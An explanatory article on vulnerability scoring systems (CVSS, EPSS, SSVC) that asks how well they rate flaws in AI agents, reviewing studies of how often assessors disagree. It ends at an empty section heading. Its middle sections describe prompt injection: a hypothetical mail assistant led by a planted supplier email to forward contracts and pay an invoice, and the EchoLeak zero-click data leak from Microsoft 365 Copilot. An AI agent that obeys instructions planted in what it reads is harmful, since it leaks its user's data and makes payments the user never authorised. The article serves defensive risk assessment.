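# Measuring the risk of AI agent vulnerabilities when attackers adapt

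## What is a vulnerability score, and why are AI agents hard to score?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's owner never intended, such as reading other people's files or running commands on someone else's machine. Large organisations learn of more flaws than they can repair at once, so their security teams start with those that have the highest vulnerability scores. To score a flaw, an analyst rates a few of its properties, and a formula turns the ratings into a number. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) points out that scoring a flaw too high takes effort away from other work, and scoring it too low can leave a dangerous flaw open for too long.

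Analysts usually score vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It dates from 2004 and is owned and maintained by FIRST, a US non-profit that serves computer security response teams. CVSS describes flaws in software, hardware and firmware. AI agents are a newer kind of target, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, files, browsers or payments. Analysts already use CVSS to rate flaws in agents. AIVSS, a scoring system for agents from the software security foundation OWASP, starts from a CVSS score and adds to it.

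### How CVSS arrives at a number

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* calculates the base score from eight ratings of the flaw itself. The ratings reflect a reasonable worst case across all the environments where people run the software.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
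| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for Low and High if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker must do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
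| Confidentiality | How much protected information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability | How far the attacker can shut the service down | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

A "security authority" here is whatever enforces access control: an application, an operating system, a sandbox. The arithmetic has two halves, one for how easy the attack is and one for how much harm it does:

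- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
- ISS = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)
- Impact = 6.42 × ISS if Scope is Unchanged, or 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15 if it is Changed

The base score is the sum of Exploitability and Impact, multiplied by 1.08 if Scope is Changed, then capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

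The constants in the CVSS formula were fitted to expert judgments rather than measured. According to FIRST, its working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced the sorting. The group accepted errors of half a point, so a flaw that its members considered High can score anywhere between 6.6 and 9.3. A CVSS score is best read as a smoothed ranking of expert opinion, so an 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4.

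Two optional groups of metrics can adjust the base score. Temporal metrics cover factors that change over time, such as whether working attack code is circulating, and Environmental metrics let an organisation account for its own defences and priorities. Most readers never see either, because the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of known flaws, publishes only base scores.

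FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) dropped the Scope metric. Under v3.1, an analyst who found a scope change gave a single set of impact ratings, for the component that suffered the worst impact. Under v4.0, the analyst rates confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for the "subsequent systems" that the attack reaches through it. Version 4.0 also has Supplemental metrics, which give context but do not change the score.

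### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a flaw is if someone exploits it. Risk combines how likely harm is with how large it would be, in a given deployment and over a given period. A flaw has the same base score on a disconnected test machine as on a payroll server, though the risks are very different.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* has a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk", which warns against assessing risk with CVSS alone. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) repeats the point in a heading about the base score. Likelihood has a small effect on v3.1 scores through the Temporal metrics. All else being equal, a vulnerability with no known attack code scores 9% lower than one with easy attack tools that anyone can get.

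Many users still treat the score as a measure of risk. The same v3.1 guide describes the payment card industry's security standard, which requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. Wunder and colleagues relay earlier criticism that companies often use the base score directly as a risk rating. This is understandable, since databases publish the base score, while a full risk assessment takes time and local knowledge.

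### Agents and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in text an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. It is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions contained in that material.

An AI assistant might be able to read a user's incoming mail, send mail, delete files and pay invoices. An attacker could send an email that looks like a supplier's note but includes instructions for the assistant to forward last month's contracts and pay an invoice. If the assistant complies, the mail server, the file store and the payment service have all worked correctly, because each received a valid request from an authorised account.

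A flaw of this sort is harder to score than an ordinary one because attacks that exploit it may work only some of the time. A server with a missing password check lets the attacker in every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and their behaviour depends on the rest of their input, so the same malicious email may fail in one inbox and succeed in the next. CVSS barely accounts for this. In v3.1, Low complexity means that the attacker can expect "repeatable success", and High covers everything less certain. FIRST adds in a footnote that the rating does not measure the amount of effort. In v4.0, FIRST states that Attack Complexity has nothing to do with the number of attempts. Repeated tries count only under a new metric, Attack Requirements, as one reason to choose Present over None, so an attack that works half the time would get the same rating as one that works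 once in five hundred tries.

The harm also depends on what the agent has permission to do, which the customer decides as much as the vendor does. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, ran suspicious add-ons for an open agent platform inside a monitored sandbox. The attacks they confirmed were concentrated in tools that could write files, run commands or start new processes. Read-only tools accounted for almost none, although the agent called them often. These proportions may differ for newer models and for attacks that arrive by email, since the study tested add-ons on an agent running GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. Read access can still cause harm, because an agent with any channel to the outside can leak whatever it can read.

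Finally, there may be no patch that closes the flaw. A programmer can add a missing password check, but the mail assistant's job includes both reading text from strangers and acting on text, and no single line of code separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones. The vendor can filter incoming messages, block a route by which data escapes or withdraw a permission, but each of these stops only some attacks. The v3.1 metric for repairs does not fit this situation well. It multiplies the score by 0.95 for a complete vendor fix and by 0.96 for a temporary one.

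### Scoring the mail assistant

Suppose the assistant reads every message as it arrives. The attacker can be anywhere on the internet (Attack Vector: Network) and needs no account (Privileges Required: None) or help from the user (User Interaction: None). Stolen correspondence makes Confidentiality High, and false payments make Integrity High. FIRST counts deleted files under Integrity as long as the service keeps running, so Availability is None.

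Attack Complexity takes some judgement. An analyst who has seen the attack work will probably rate it Low. With Scope Unchanged, Exploitability is then 3.89 and Impact is 5.18, which gives a score of 9.1 (Critical). An analyst who counts the model's unpredictability as a condition beyond the attacker's control rates Attack Complexity High, which lowers the score to 7.4 (High severity).

Scope is even harder to score, because the guide's worked examples support both answers. A web application and a database that share credentials fall under one authority, and scope does not change where a valid path across the boundary already exists. The assistant acts with its user's credentials along paths the user set up, which suggests Unchanged. But a website flaw that harms visitors' browsers counts as a change, and a bank's payment service is at least as separate from a mail assistant as a browser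 is from a website, which suggests Changed. With Scope Changed, the formula gives 10.4, which is capped at 10.0. Under v4.0, the analyst would record the harm to the bank account as an impact on a subsequent system. This is clearer, but someone still has to decide which components count as part of the assistant.

Now put the assistant, with the same flaw, in two imaginary offices.

| | Small practice | Finance department |
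| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that one malicious email works | 1 in 200 | 1 in 3 |
| Largest payment without approval | €200 | €50,000 |
| Deleted files | Recoverable for 30 days | Gone at once |
| Mailboxes served | 1 | 400 |
| CVSS v3.1 base score | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The base score includes none of the factors in the first four rows. Integrity was already High, so a larger payment limit cannot raise it, and FIRST lists monetary losses and the number of customers as outside the scope of CVSS. The base score also leaves out whether anyone can undo the damage. Version 4.0 has a Recovery metric, but it is Supplemental and doesn't affect the score. The attacker's persistence is missing too, although an attack that works once in 200 tries is a greater risk when sending another email costs almost nothing.

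The Environmental metrics partly fix this. If the practice declares that a loss of confidentiality or integrity would do it only limited damage, and the finance department declares that either would be catastrophic, their scores become 7.0 and 9.8. This separation is useful, but it comes entirely from two declarations on a three-step scale, and swapping the success rates in the top row would not change the scores.

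### EchoLeak

A real case shows how much these judgements matter. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak confidential data by sending its user an email. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, classes it as "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to do anything. The flaw put at risk whatever Copilot could retrieve, which included email, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations, according to UNU's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

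The flaw, publicly identified as CVE-2025-32711, has two official scores. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives Microsoft's base score as 9.3 (Critical) and the NVD's as 7.5 (High), both under CVSS v3.1. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) shows that the two ratings match on six of eight metrics. Microsoft rated Scope as Changed and Integrity as Low, while the NVD's analysts rated them Unchanged and None, noting that they could find no integrity impact and "No identification of security boundaries being crossed".

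Changing only the Scope rating raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and changing only the Integrity rating raises it to 8.2. Both changes are needed to reach Critical. The dispute over Scope is the same one that came up with the mail assistant. Crossing a trust boundary is the essence of the *EchoLeak* attack, but the public description accompanying the record is a single sentence that doesn't mention a boundary, so the NVD's caution is understandable. Microsoft's own Temporal ratings, which reflect an official fix and no known attack code, lower its 9.3 to 8.1, giving the flaw a third defensible score.

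None of the three numbers measures the likelihood of an attack. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. The same GCVE entry lists an EPSS score of 7.2% on 16 November 2026. EPSS is a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. That figure is hard to interpret because Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers more than a year earlier, as TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported.

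The repair closed one route, but in Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) warned that the technique might turn up in other chatbots and agents. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on that account in June 2025, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and traced them to a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A vendor can rarely remove all three from an assistant and still have a product. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), made public in October 2025, describes another Copilot flaw that let outsiders obtain information through injected commands. The description is too short to tell whether the two flaws share a mechanism, so the pattern Willison found across products is better evidence that the weakness remains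 after individual fixes.

### Reliability and validity

The split over EchoLeak is a failure of reliability, the degree to which different assessors, or one assessor at different times, give the same score. If one analyst scores a report on the mail assistant 9.1 and another scores it 7.4, the team's order of work depends on who was on duty. One split is weak evidence about CVSS in general, but Wunder and colleagues also found inconsistent ratings among professional users.

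Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people use it to decide. If every analyst gave every injection flaw in every agent exactly 9.1, the scores would be perfectly reliable, but they wouldn't help a team with forty such flaws decide which to fix first.

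## Do different assessors give the same vulnerability the same score?

Different assessors often give the same vulnerability different scores, and the same assessor may score it differently months later. The most direct evidence comes from Wunder and colleagues, who asked 196 people who use CVSS v3.1 at work to score short descriptions of real vulnerabilities, then asked some of them again nine months later.

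### A survey of 196 CVSS users

The project began in June 2020 with a discussion among three people who had scored vulnerabilities regularly since 2013 or 2014. One recalled scoring the same flaw twice, with no new information, and getting different results. The researchers then ran a pilot in which 18 experienced users rated ten flaws each. Eight said Scope was hard to judge, and seven had trouble telling a Network attack from an Adjacent one, which comes from the same local network. Several felt worn out by the end, so the main survey gave each person only four flaws.

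The main survey concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. Pilot raters had said that the other five metrics depended on facts about the software that a short description leaves out, such as which data it holds. The researchers also picked common types of flaw that already caused arguments at work, so an average flaw may cause less disagreement than the survey found.

Participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. The researchers assigned them at random to two groups, each with its own four flaws.

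| Flaw | Metric | How raters split | Answer under FIRST's guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious PDF opened in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | About 70% Network, 30% Local | Network |
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | About 60% Local, 40% Network | Local |
| Banking app that fails to check a server's identity | Attack Vector | About 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | Network |
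| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | 76% Required | Required |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | 58% Required | Required |
| Both scripting flaws | Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | Changed |
| Chrome, Acrobat and a database injection flaw | Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | Unchanged |

A reasonable person can misscore the two PDF flaws because in both cases the file arrives over a network and then does its damage on the victim's own computer. In its examples, FIRST scores the browser flaw as Network and the document-reader flaw as Local, but it also recommends Network where the victim could load the file either way.

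Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected type, the victim has to click a crafted link, which is plainly an interaction. In the stored type, the code is saved on the page and runs for everyone who opens it. Opening the page counts as an interaction under FIRST's documentation, but many raters either didn't know this or didn't accept it.

Raters did worst on Scope. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins. Raters chose Changed about 40% of the time whether the correct answer was Changed or Unchanged, so their answers carried almost no information about the vulnerability.

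These disagreements can change a score substantially. If the Chrome flaw's other six ratings stay at their published values, its score can be 7.8, 8.6, 8.8 or 9.6, depending on the answers for Attack Vector and Scope.

The survey also included two weaknesses that do no damage on their own: a web server that reveals its version and a cookie that lacks a protective setting. Both should therefore score 0, but only 9.2% of raters scored the first as 0 and only 7.1% scored the second as 0. One participant decided on a Low score first, then arbitrarily chose a Physical attack vector to get it. Reviews of AI agents are likely to turn up many weaknesses of this kind, such as a permission broader than the task needs.

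### The same people nine months later

In the follow-up, 59 participants rescored two vulnerabilities from the first round, along with two new ones. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them gave a different severity rating the second time, which appears to count anyone who changed their rating of at least one of the two repeated vulnerabilities. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down, so the participants had not simply become stricter.

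The instability also appears to have been widespread. If every repeated rating had the same 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one of their two ratings, which matches the result. If a few careless raters had made most of the changes, fewer people would have changed a rating.

### Are the metrics or the raters to blame?

Wunder and colleagues blame inconsistent scores on the metrics and the documentation more than on the raters. They used a regression to predict how many of each person's answers matched FIRST's guidance. Years of experience with CVSS had no detectable effect, and neither did people's own estimates of how well they knew the documentation. All the personal factors together explained about 12% of the variation.

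Participants who used the official documents during assessments tended to give better answers, as did those who correctly answered questions about documented cases. Over 30% of participants had never consulted the documents. When asked what the Availability metric covers, 57% included the availability of data, although FIRST's guide restricts the metric to the performance and operation of the service.

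The Scope results are better evidence that the metrics are at fault than the weak regression is. A large group of experienced people answered in nearly the same proportions for five quite different flaws, which is hard to explain by a lack of skill. The regression doesn't prove that the metrics are at fault, because four flaws per person give a noisy measure of skill.

Still, about three quarters of participants called CVSS useful and over 70% wanted to keep using it, although almost half agreed that it had too much inconsistency. The participant who called it a "veneer of objectivity" also compared it to democracy, as the worst system apart from all the others. Another wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." There is a good case for that view, since two colleagues can compare their lists of ratings to see exactly where they differ, which a single number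 doesn't show.

### Other raters and public databases

In an earlier survey, published in 2015, Holm and Afridi asked 384 people to score vulnerabilities using CVSS version 2. Each person assessed three fixed vulnerabilities and seven random ones from the NVD. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38% of the evaluations fell in a different severity band from the NVD's. Because this figure compares raters with the NVD, whose scores may be wrong, it doesn't directly measure how much the raters disagreed with each other.

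In *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) tested whether security knowledge helps people score vulnerabilities accurately. They recruited 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 security students, and 19 professionals with a median of six years in the field. After an introductory seminar, participants had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from their public descriptions. The reference answers came from FIRST's expert group. The researchers left out the Scope metric because that group was still debating it and even the designers of CVSS had difficulty identifying its correct value.

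Security knowledge clearly helped on the three impact metrics, where security students and professionals each had less than half the odds of error of untrained students. Professional experience made little further difference, except on User Interaction. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), gives error rates on that metric of 28% for professionals and 45% for each group of students. On Attack Complexity, professionals and security students were both wrong 35% of the time.

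Among the professionals, each extra year of experience was associated with lower odds of error on User Interaction and Privileges Required. This seems to conflict with the survey of 196 users, where years of experience made no difference. But only 13 professionals supplied their backgrounds, and all were new to CVSS v3, while the survey participants already used CVSS at work. Having some security knowledge probably matters much more than having additional years of scoring experience.

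Assessors also disagree outside the laboratory, although laboratory conditions could exaggerate the problem because a vendor scoring its own product knows more than a volunteer with a paragraph of text. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's ratings with those of the organisations that register flaws, many of them vendors. Of 43,997 flaws that both had rated, 26,931 (61%) had different scores. After allowing for other factors, vendors that disagreed with the NVD tended to score about 1.2 points higher. Microsoft likewise scored EchoLeak higher than the NVD did.

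The researchers also found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws that had the same description, type of weakness and affected product. In 75 of these groups (47%), Microsoft's own ratings differed. Some of those differences may be correct, because vendors reuse template descriptions for flaws with different effects, but a reader with only the description cannot reconstruct the score.

Agreement appears to have improved since 2025. The share of organisations that typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric fell from 48% to 16%. But this comparison counts a flaw as agreement when the NVD published no score of its own, so the share would also fall if the NVD rescored fewer flaws. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement is real.

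### The formula is a separate question

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested how well the CVSS formula reflects the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS. The study came from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the NVD, and used 66 combinations of ratings that cover 90% of the flaws in the NVD. Twelve members of FIRST's expert group compared the combinations in pairs and said whether the two were equally severe, or whether one was more severe or much more severe.

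The program turned each expert's answers into a ranking, and a voting procedure merged the 12 rankings into one. The researchers then searched for the scores that fit the merged ranking while staying as close as possible to the CVSS scores. These differed from the CVSS scores by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. That is a good result for a formula with odd-looking constants, although the test is lenient because it uses the closest scores that fit.

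The 12 experts received ready-made ratings, so none of them had to read about a flaw and decide how to rate it. The study supports how the formula turns ratings into a score, but it doesn't help an analyst decide which ratings are right. For the Chrome flaw, changing Scope from Unchanged to Changed adds 0.8 points to the score, about six times the formula's average error.

### Agreement by luck

Raw percentages of agreement can mislead, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Suppose two raters each label 100 findings without reading them. Each calls 90 of them High and 10 Medium, independently of the other. On average the results are:

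| | Second rater: High | Second rater: Medium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rater: High | 81 | 9 |
| First rater: Medium | 9 | 1 |

The raters agree on 82 findings out of 100, which sounds respectable. Statisticians correct for luck with a formula of this shape:

Corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The well-known versions differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

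Cohen's kappa assumes that a rater who calls 90% of findings High would also guess High 90% of the time. For two such raters, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Observed agreement is also 0.82, so kappa is 0.

Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard cases and that a lopsided set of labels is a sign that most cases were easy. With two categories, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of findings the raters call High. Here, chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.78.

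Krippendorff's alpha pools everyone's labels and treats the raters as interchangeable. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can penalize small disagreements less than large ones. In this example it is about 0.005, close to kappa.

The gap between 0 and 0.78 arises because one label is much more common than the other. Kappa, alpha and AC1 would all be about 0.64 if each rater had called half the findings High and they still agreed on 82.

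The raters in the first case were guessing, which seems to favor kappa, but careful raters could produce the same table. Suppose all 100 findings really are High, and each rater reads them carefully but mislabels ten at random. Both raters are then right 90% of the time, and 0.78 is a fair description of their work. We cannot tell from the counts alone whether raters were guessing or carefully rating uniform findings.

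Kappa is the more useful warning for a team that uses the labels to decide what can wait, because each rater would postpone ten findings and only one would be on both lists. AC1 can be high even when raters disagree almost completely about the exceptions, which determine the order of work. It is therefore sensible to publish the full table of ratings along with more than one statistic. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which includes a rater study of AIVSS, reports exact agreement, alpha and AC2 (a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses).

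When kappa gives partial credit for close scores, its value also depends on how the penalty grows with the gap between them. For *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and came within one level on 96.7%. Kappa for the same ratings was 0.58 when the penalty grew in proportion to the gap, and 0.73 when it grew with the square of the gap, which penalizes small disagreements less.

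Wunder and colleagues followed Gwet's advice and used another measure, Finn's coefficient. It compares the variance of the ratings with the variance that would result if raters chose every value equally often. For a 60/40 split on Scope, those variances are 0.24 and 0.25, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.24/0.25 = 0.04. The five measured values ranged from 0.035 to 0.080, which is close to no agreement.

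Finn's coefficient also assumes that the possible values are evenly spaced. On Attack Vector it was 0.33 for the Chrome flaw and 0.75 for the banking app, although the raters split in similar proportions, because Network and Adjacent are one step apart on the scale while Network and Local are two. But the CVSS weights are not evenly spaced, and Adjacent is much closer to Local than to Network. The disputed rating changes the severity band only for the banking app, despite its higher coefficient. Switching the banking app from Network to Adjacent lowers its score from 7.4 to 6.8, which moves it from High to Medium, while switching the Chrome flaw from Network to Local lowers its score from 8.8 to 7.8, which is still High.

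### Do bands make the disagreement harmless?

Many teams use only the severity bands, and assessors can disagree a good deal about a vulnerability's ratings but still put it in the same band. For the stored scripting flaw, assessors could choose any combination of answers on User Interaction and Scope, and the score would stay between 4.6 and 6.4 as long as the other ratings matched the NVD's. The flaw would therefore always be Medium.

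Assessors disagreed more widely about a flaw in runC, a tool for running isolated software packages. Zhang and colleagues collected four organisations' ratings of it and asked two analysts who had carried out the attack to add their own. The raters used all three possible values for Privileges Required (None, Low and High), and they also disagreed on Attack Complexity. But all five sets of ratings give scores from 7.5 to 8.6, which all count as High severity.

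The 2018 version of the student experiment supports this more relaxed view. Most errors were one step on a metric's scale, and the overall severity estimates were only slightly off.

However, the 38% in Holm and Afridi's survey and the 43% in the nine-month follow-up count only ratings that changed band. These shares are large even though they leave out score differences within a band. Sorting scores into bands hides differences in the middle of a range but magnifies small ones at the edges, as with the banking app.

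The effect of a scoring difference then depends on whether the team treats neighboring severity bands differently. If it repairs High and Critical flaws on the same schedule, the Chrome flaw's range from 7.8 to 9.6 doesn't affect when it gets fixed. If Medium flaws can wait for the next release, a difference of 0.6 points on the banking app could mean months of exposure. Wider bands would raise agreement further, but only because they would distinguish between fewer flaws. If every flaw were rated High, all raters would agree, but the ratings wouldn't help the team decide which to fix first.

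### Would better rubrics or training help?

Some of the errors look fixable. For instance, a written rule already covers stored cross-site scripting, and a scoring tool could show it when the assessor chooses a score. Wunder and colleagues recommend building fuller guidance into the online calculator, which 77% of their participants used. People who consulted the documents scored better, but this may be because careful people are more likely to look things up.

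FIRST has already tried clearer wording. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), version 3.1 kept the formula but clarified several definitions, including Scope, to reduce inconsistent scoring. The survey tested version 3.1 with 196 users, who still split 60/40 on Scope. Some questions need to be replaced rather than reworded, and FIRST replaced Scope in version 4.0.

The evidence on training is mixed. In the experiment with students and professionals, everyone attended the same seminar but many errors remained, though participants had only three minutes per flaw. In the survey, FIRST's courses made no visible difference, but at most 13 of the 196 participants had taken either course, which is too few to show much.

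Raters often lack the facts, which is a harder problem because a better rubric cannot supply them. Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD, six registering organisations and seven further experts why their scores differed. In five of the 12 example flaws they discuss, the public description was too thin to justify a rating. In five, including some of the same flaws, an organisation probably had information that the NVD lacked. NVD analysts said that they may assume the worst when key details are missing. Pete Allor, a senior director at the software company Red Hat, told CyberScoop that the NVD had 11 analysts for 20,000 to 40,000 flaws a year, so they scored on limited knowledge.

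Assessors can also give different scores without either being wrong. A company that ships Linux with an extra security feature switched on can reasonably score a flaw lower than the original developers do. The two offices that run the same mail assistant with different limits can reasonably differ too, and forcing them to agree would remove information their security teams need. For agents, testers can measure much of what raters would otherwise have to guess. Analysts would disagree less over whether an injection attack has Low or High complexity if the report included how many times the tester tried it and how often it worked.

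## Do high scores pick out the vulnerabilities that get exploited?

Most of the flaws that attackers exploit have high CVSS scores, but largely because most flaws of any kind do. This is a problem of validity rather than reliability.

### The early evidence

*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) compares exploited vulnerabilities with similar ones that were not exploited, looking at how many in each group had high CVSS scores. Researchers used the same method in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer, comparing how many people smoked among patients with the disease and among similar people without it.

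The 2013 preprint *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* took 49,599 flaws from the NVD, scored under CVSS version 2, and checked which ones appeared in the security company Symantec's public records of viruses and network attacks.

| CVSS score | All flaws | Flaws with a recorded attack | Share with a recorded attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to 8.9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
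| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |
| Total | 49,599 | 1,277 | 2.6% |

A team that fixed every flaw scoring 6 or more would have fixed 1,005 of the 1,277 exploited flaws, or 79%. It would also have fixed 26,879 flaws with no recorded attack, about 27 for every exploited one. Fixing the same number of flaws at random would have covered about 56% of the exploited ones, because 56% of all flaws scored 6 or more.

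Scores of 9 or more were more informative. They covered 14% of all flaws but 48% of the exploited ones. Even so, 91% of the flaws with these scores had no recorded attack.

These raw counts may exaggerate or hide a link, because Symantec's products could miss attacks on old or rare software. So Allodi and Massacci drew random samples of flaws that resembled the exploited ones and compared high-scoring and low-scoring flaws within them. They estimated that patching by CVSS score alone would reduce risk by only about 3%. Taking account of attack code that was published or for sale on the black market raised the estimate to as much as 60%.

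Black-market sales were the stronger signal of exploitation. Criminals sell exploit kits, which are ready-made tools for attacking visitors to a website. Symantec's records included 76% of the flaws in those kits, compared with 4% of other flaws with published proof-of-concept code. The records leave out hackers who target a particular company, so the results apply best to mass attacks on ordinary users.

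### Three other ways to rank flaws

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is a public list of flaws for which there is evidence of real attacks, so security teams no longer have to guess at attackers' behaviour from a severity score. The catalog gives the date CISA added each flaw, and it held 1,226 flaws around the end of 2024.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers collect records of past attacks from network sensors and decoy machines, along with information about each flaw, including its vendor, its age, keywords in its description, its CVSS ratings, online mentions and any published attack code. A machine-learning model finds the combinations that tended to precede attacks, then uses current information to estimate each flaw's probability. FIRST publishes new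 estimates every day. The third version used 6.4 million observed exploit attempts, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). EPSS does not account for how much harm an attack would do or for an organisation's own defences.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, produces a recommended action instead of a number. The analyst works through a decision tree, in which each answer leads to the next question. CISA's version has four questions:

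- **Exploitation:** Is there no evidence of attacks, public attack code, or evidence of active attacks?
- **Automatable:** Can an attacker automate the early steps of the attack?
- **Technical impact:** Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the software or its information?
- **Mission and well-being:** Would the effect on essential work and on the public be low, medium or high?

The tree ends in one of four actions. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track\* adds closer monitoring. Attend means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors. Act means fixing it as soon as possible and involving senior leaders as well. An analyst can use an EPSS probability as an input to the tree, as CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* explains.

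### Four systems and 600 Microsoft flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The Exploitability Index here is a research tool, not Microsoft's index of the same name. It combines a neural network's analysis of a flaw's description with a record of how often attackers have exploited the same product.

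Only five flaws were in the top 100 on all four systems. Ties make this number hard to interpret, because the researchers included every flaw that tied for last place on a list. The CVSS "top 20", for instance, contained 198 flaws. The systems also measure different things, so the small overlap doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in the KEV catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, and 12 of those had CVSS scores of at least 7.0. But more than half of all 600 flaws also scored that high, so high scores were less than twice as common among the exploited flaws as in the whole set. EPSS, by contrast, gave nine of the 13 a probability of exploitation below 10% and had no score for three others.

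The 13 flaws cannot be used to test how well SSVC predicts attacks, because the researchers used the KEV catalog to answer SSVC's question about exploitation. SSVC's recommendations for these flaws changed with the rating for mission and well-being. A high rating led to Act for all 13, while a low rating led to Attend for eight and Track for five.

Koscinski and colleagues also checked the EPSS history of all 1,226 flaws in the KEV catalog, using one score per month. Only 19.9% of the flaws had ever reached a probability of 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no EPSS score before then. The researchers concluded that EPSS is unreliable as a standalone predictor.

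The missing scores are a limitation, since a team cannot act on a forecast that doesn't exist yet. But the 50% threshold is too strict, because exploitation within any given 30 days is rare and a much lower probability can rank a flaw near the top. One flaw published in December 2025 had an EPSS probability of 3.5% a week later, which placed it in the top 5%.

A low monthly probability can also add up. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* extends the EPSS estimate to a year with this formula:

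One-year probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365/30)

A 3% chance of exploitation within 30 days becomes 31% over a year if the monthly chance stays constant. The yearly figure is probably too high for flaws that attackers have already ignored for months.

That study compared vulnerability scores for software on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network that attackers disrupted in 2015. Among the 113 flaws with complete scores, one-year EPSS ranked flaws much as IronMiner did, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean an identical order). IronMiner is a threat score sold by Lockheed Martin, which employs three of the six authors. Both had only moderate correlations with CVSS. SSVC barely separated the flaws, since it gave 621 of the study's 659 records the same result, Track. The results support treating severity and likelihood as different quantities, but they can't show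 which ranking would have helped a defender most, because the study did not compare any of the rankings with later attacks.

### What happens when a team can fix only so many flaws?

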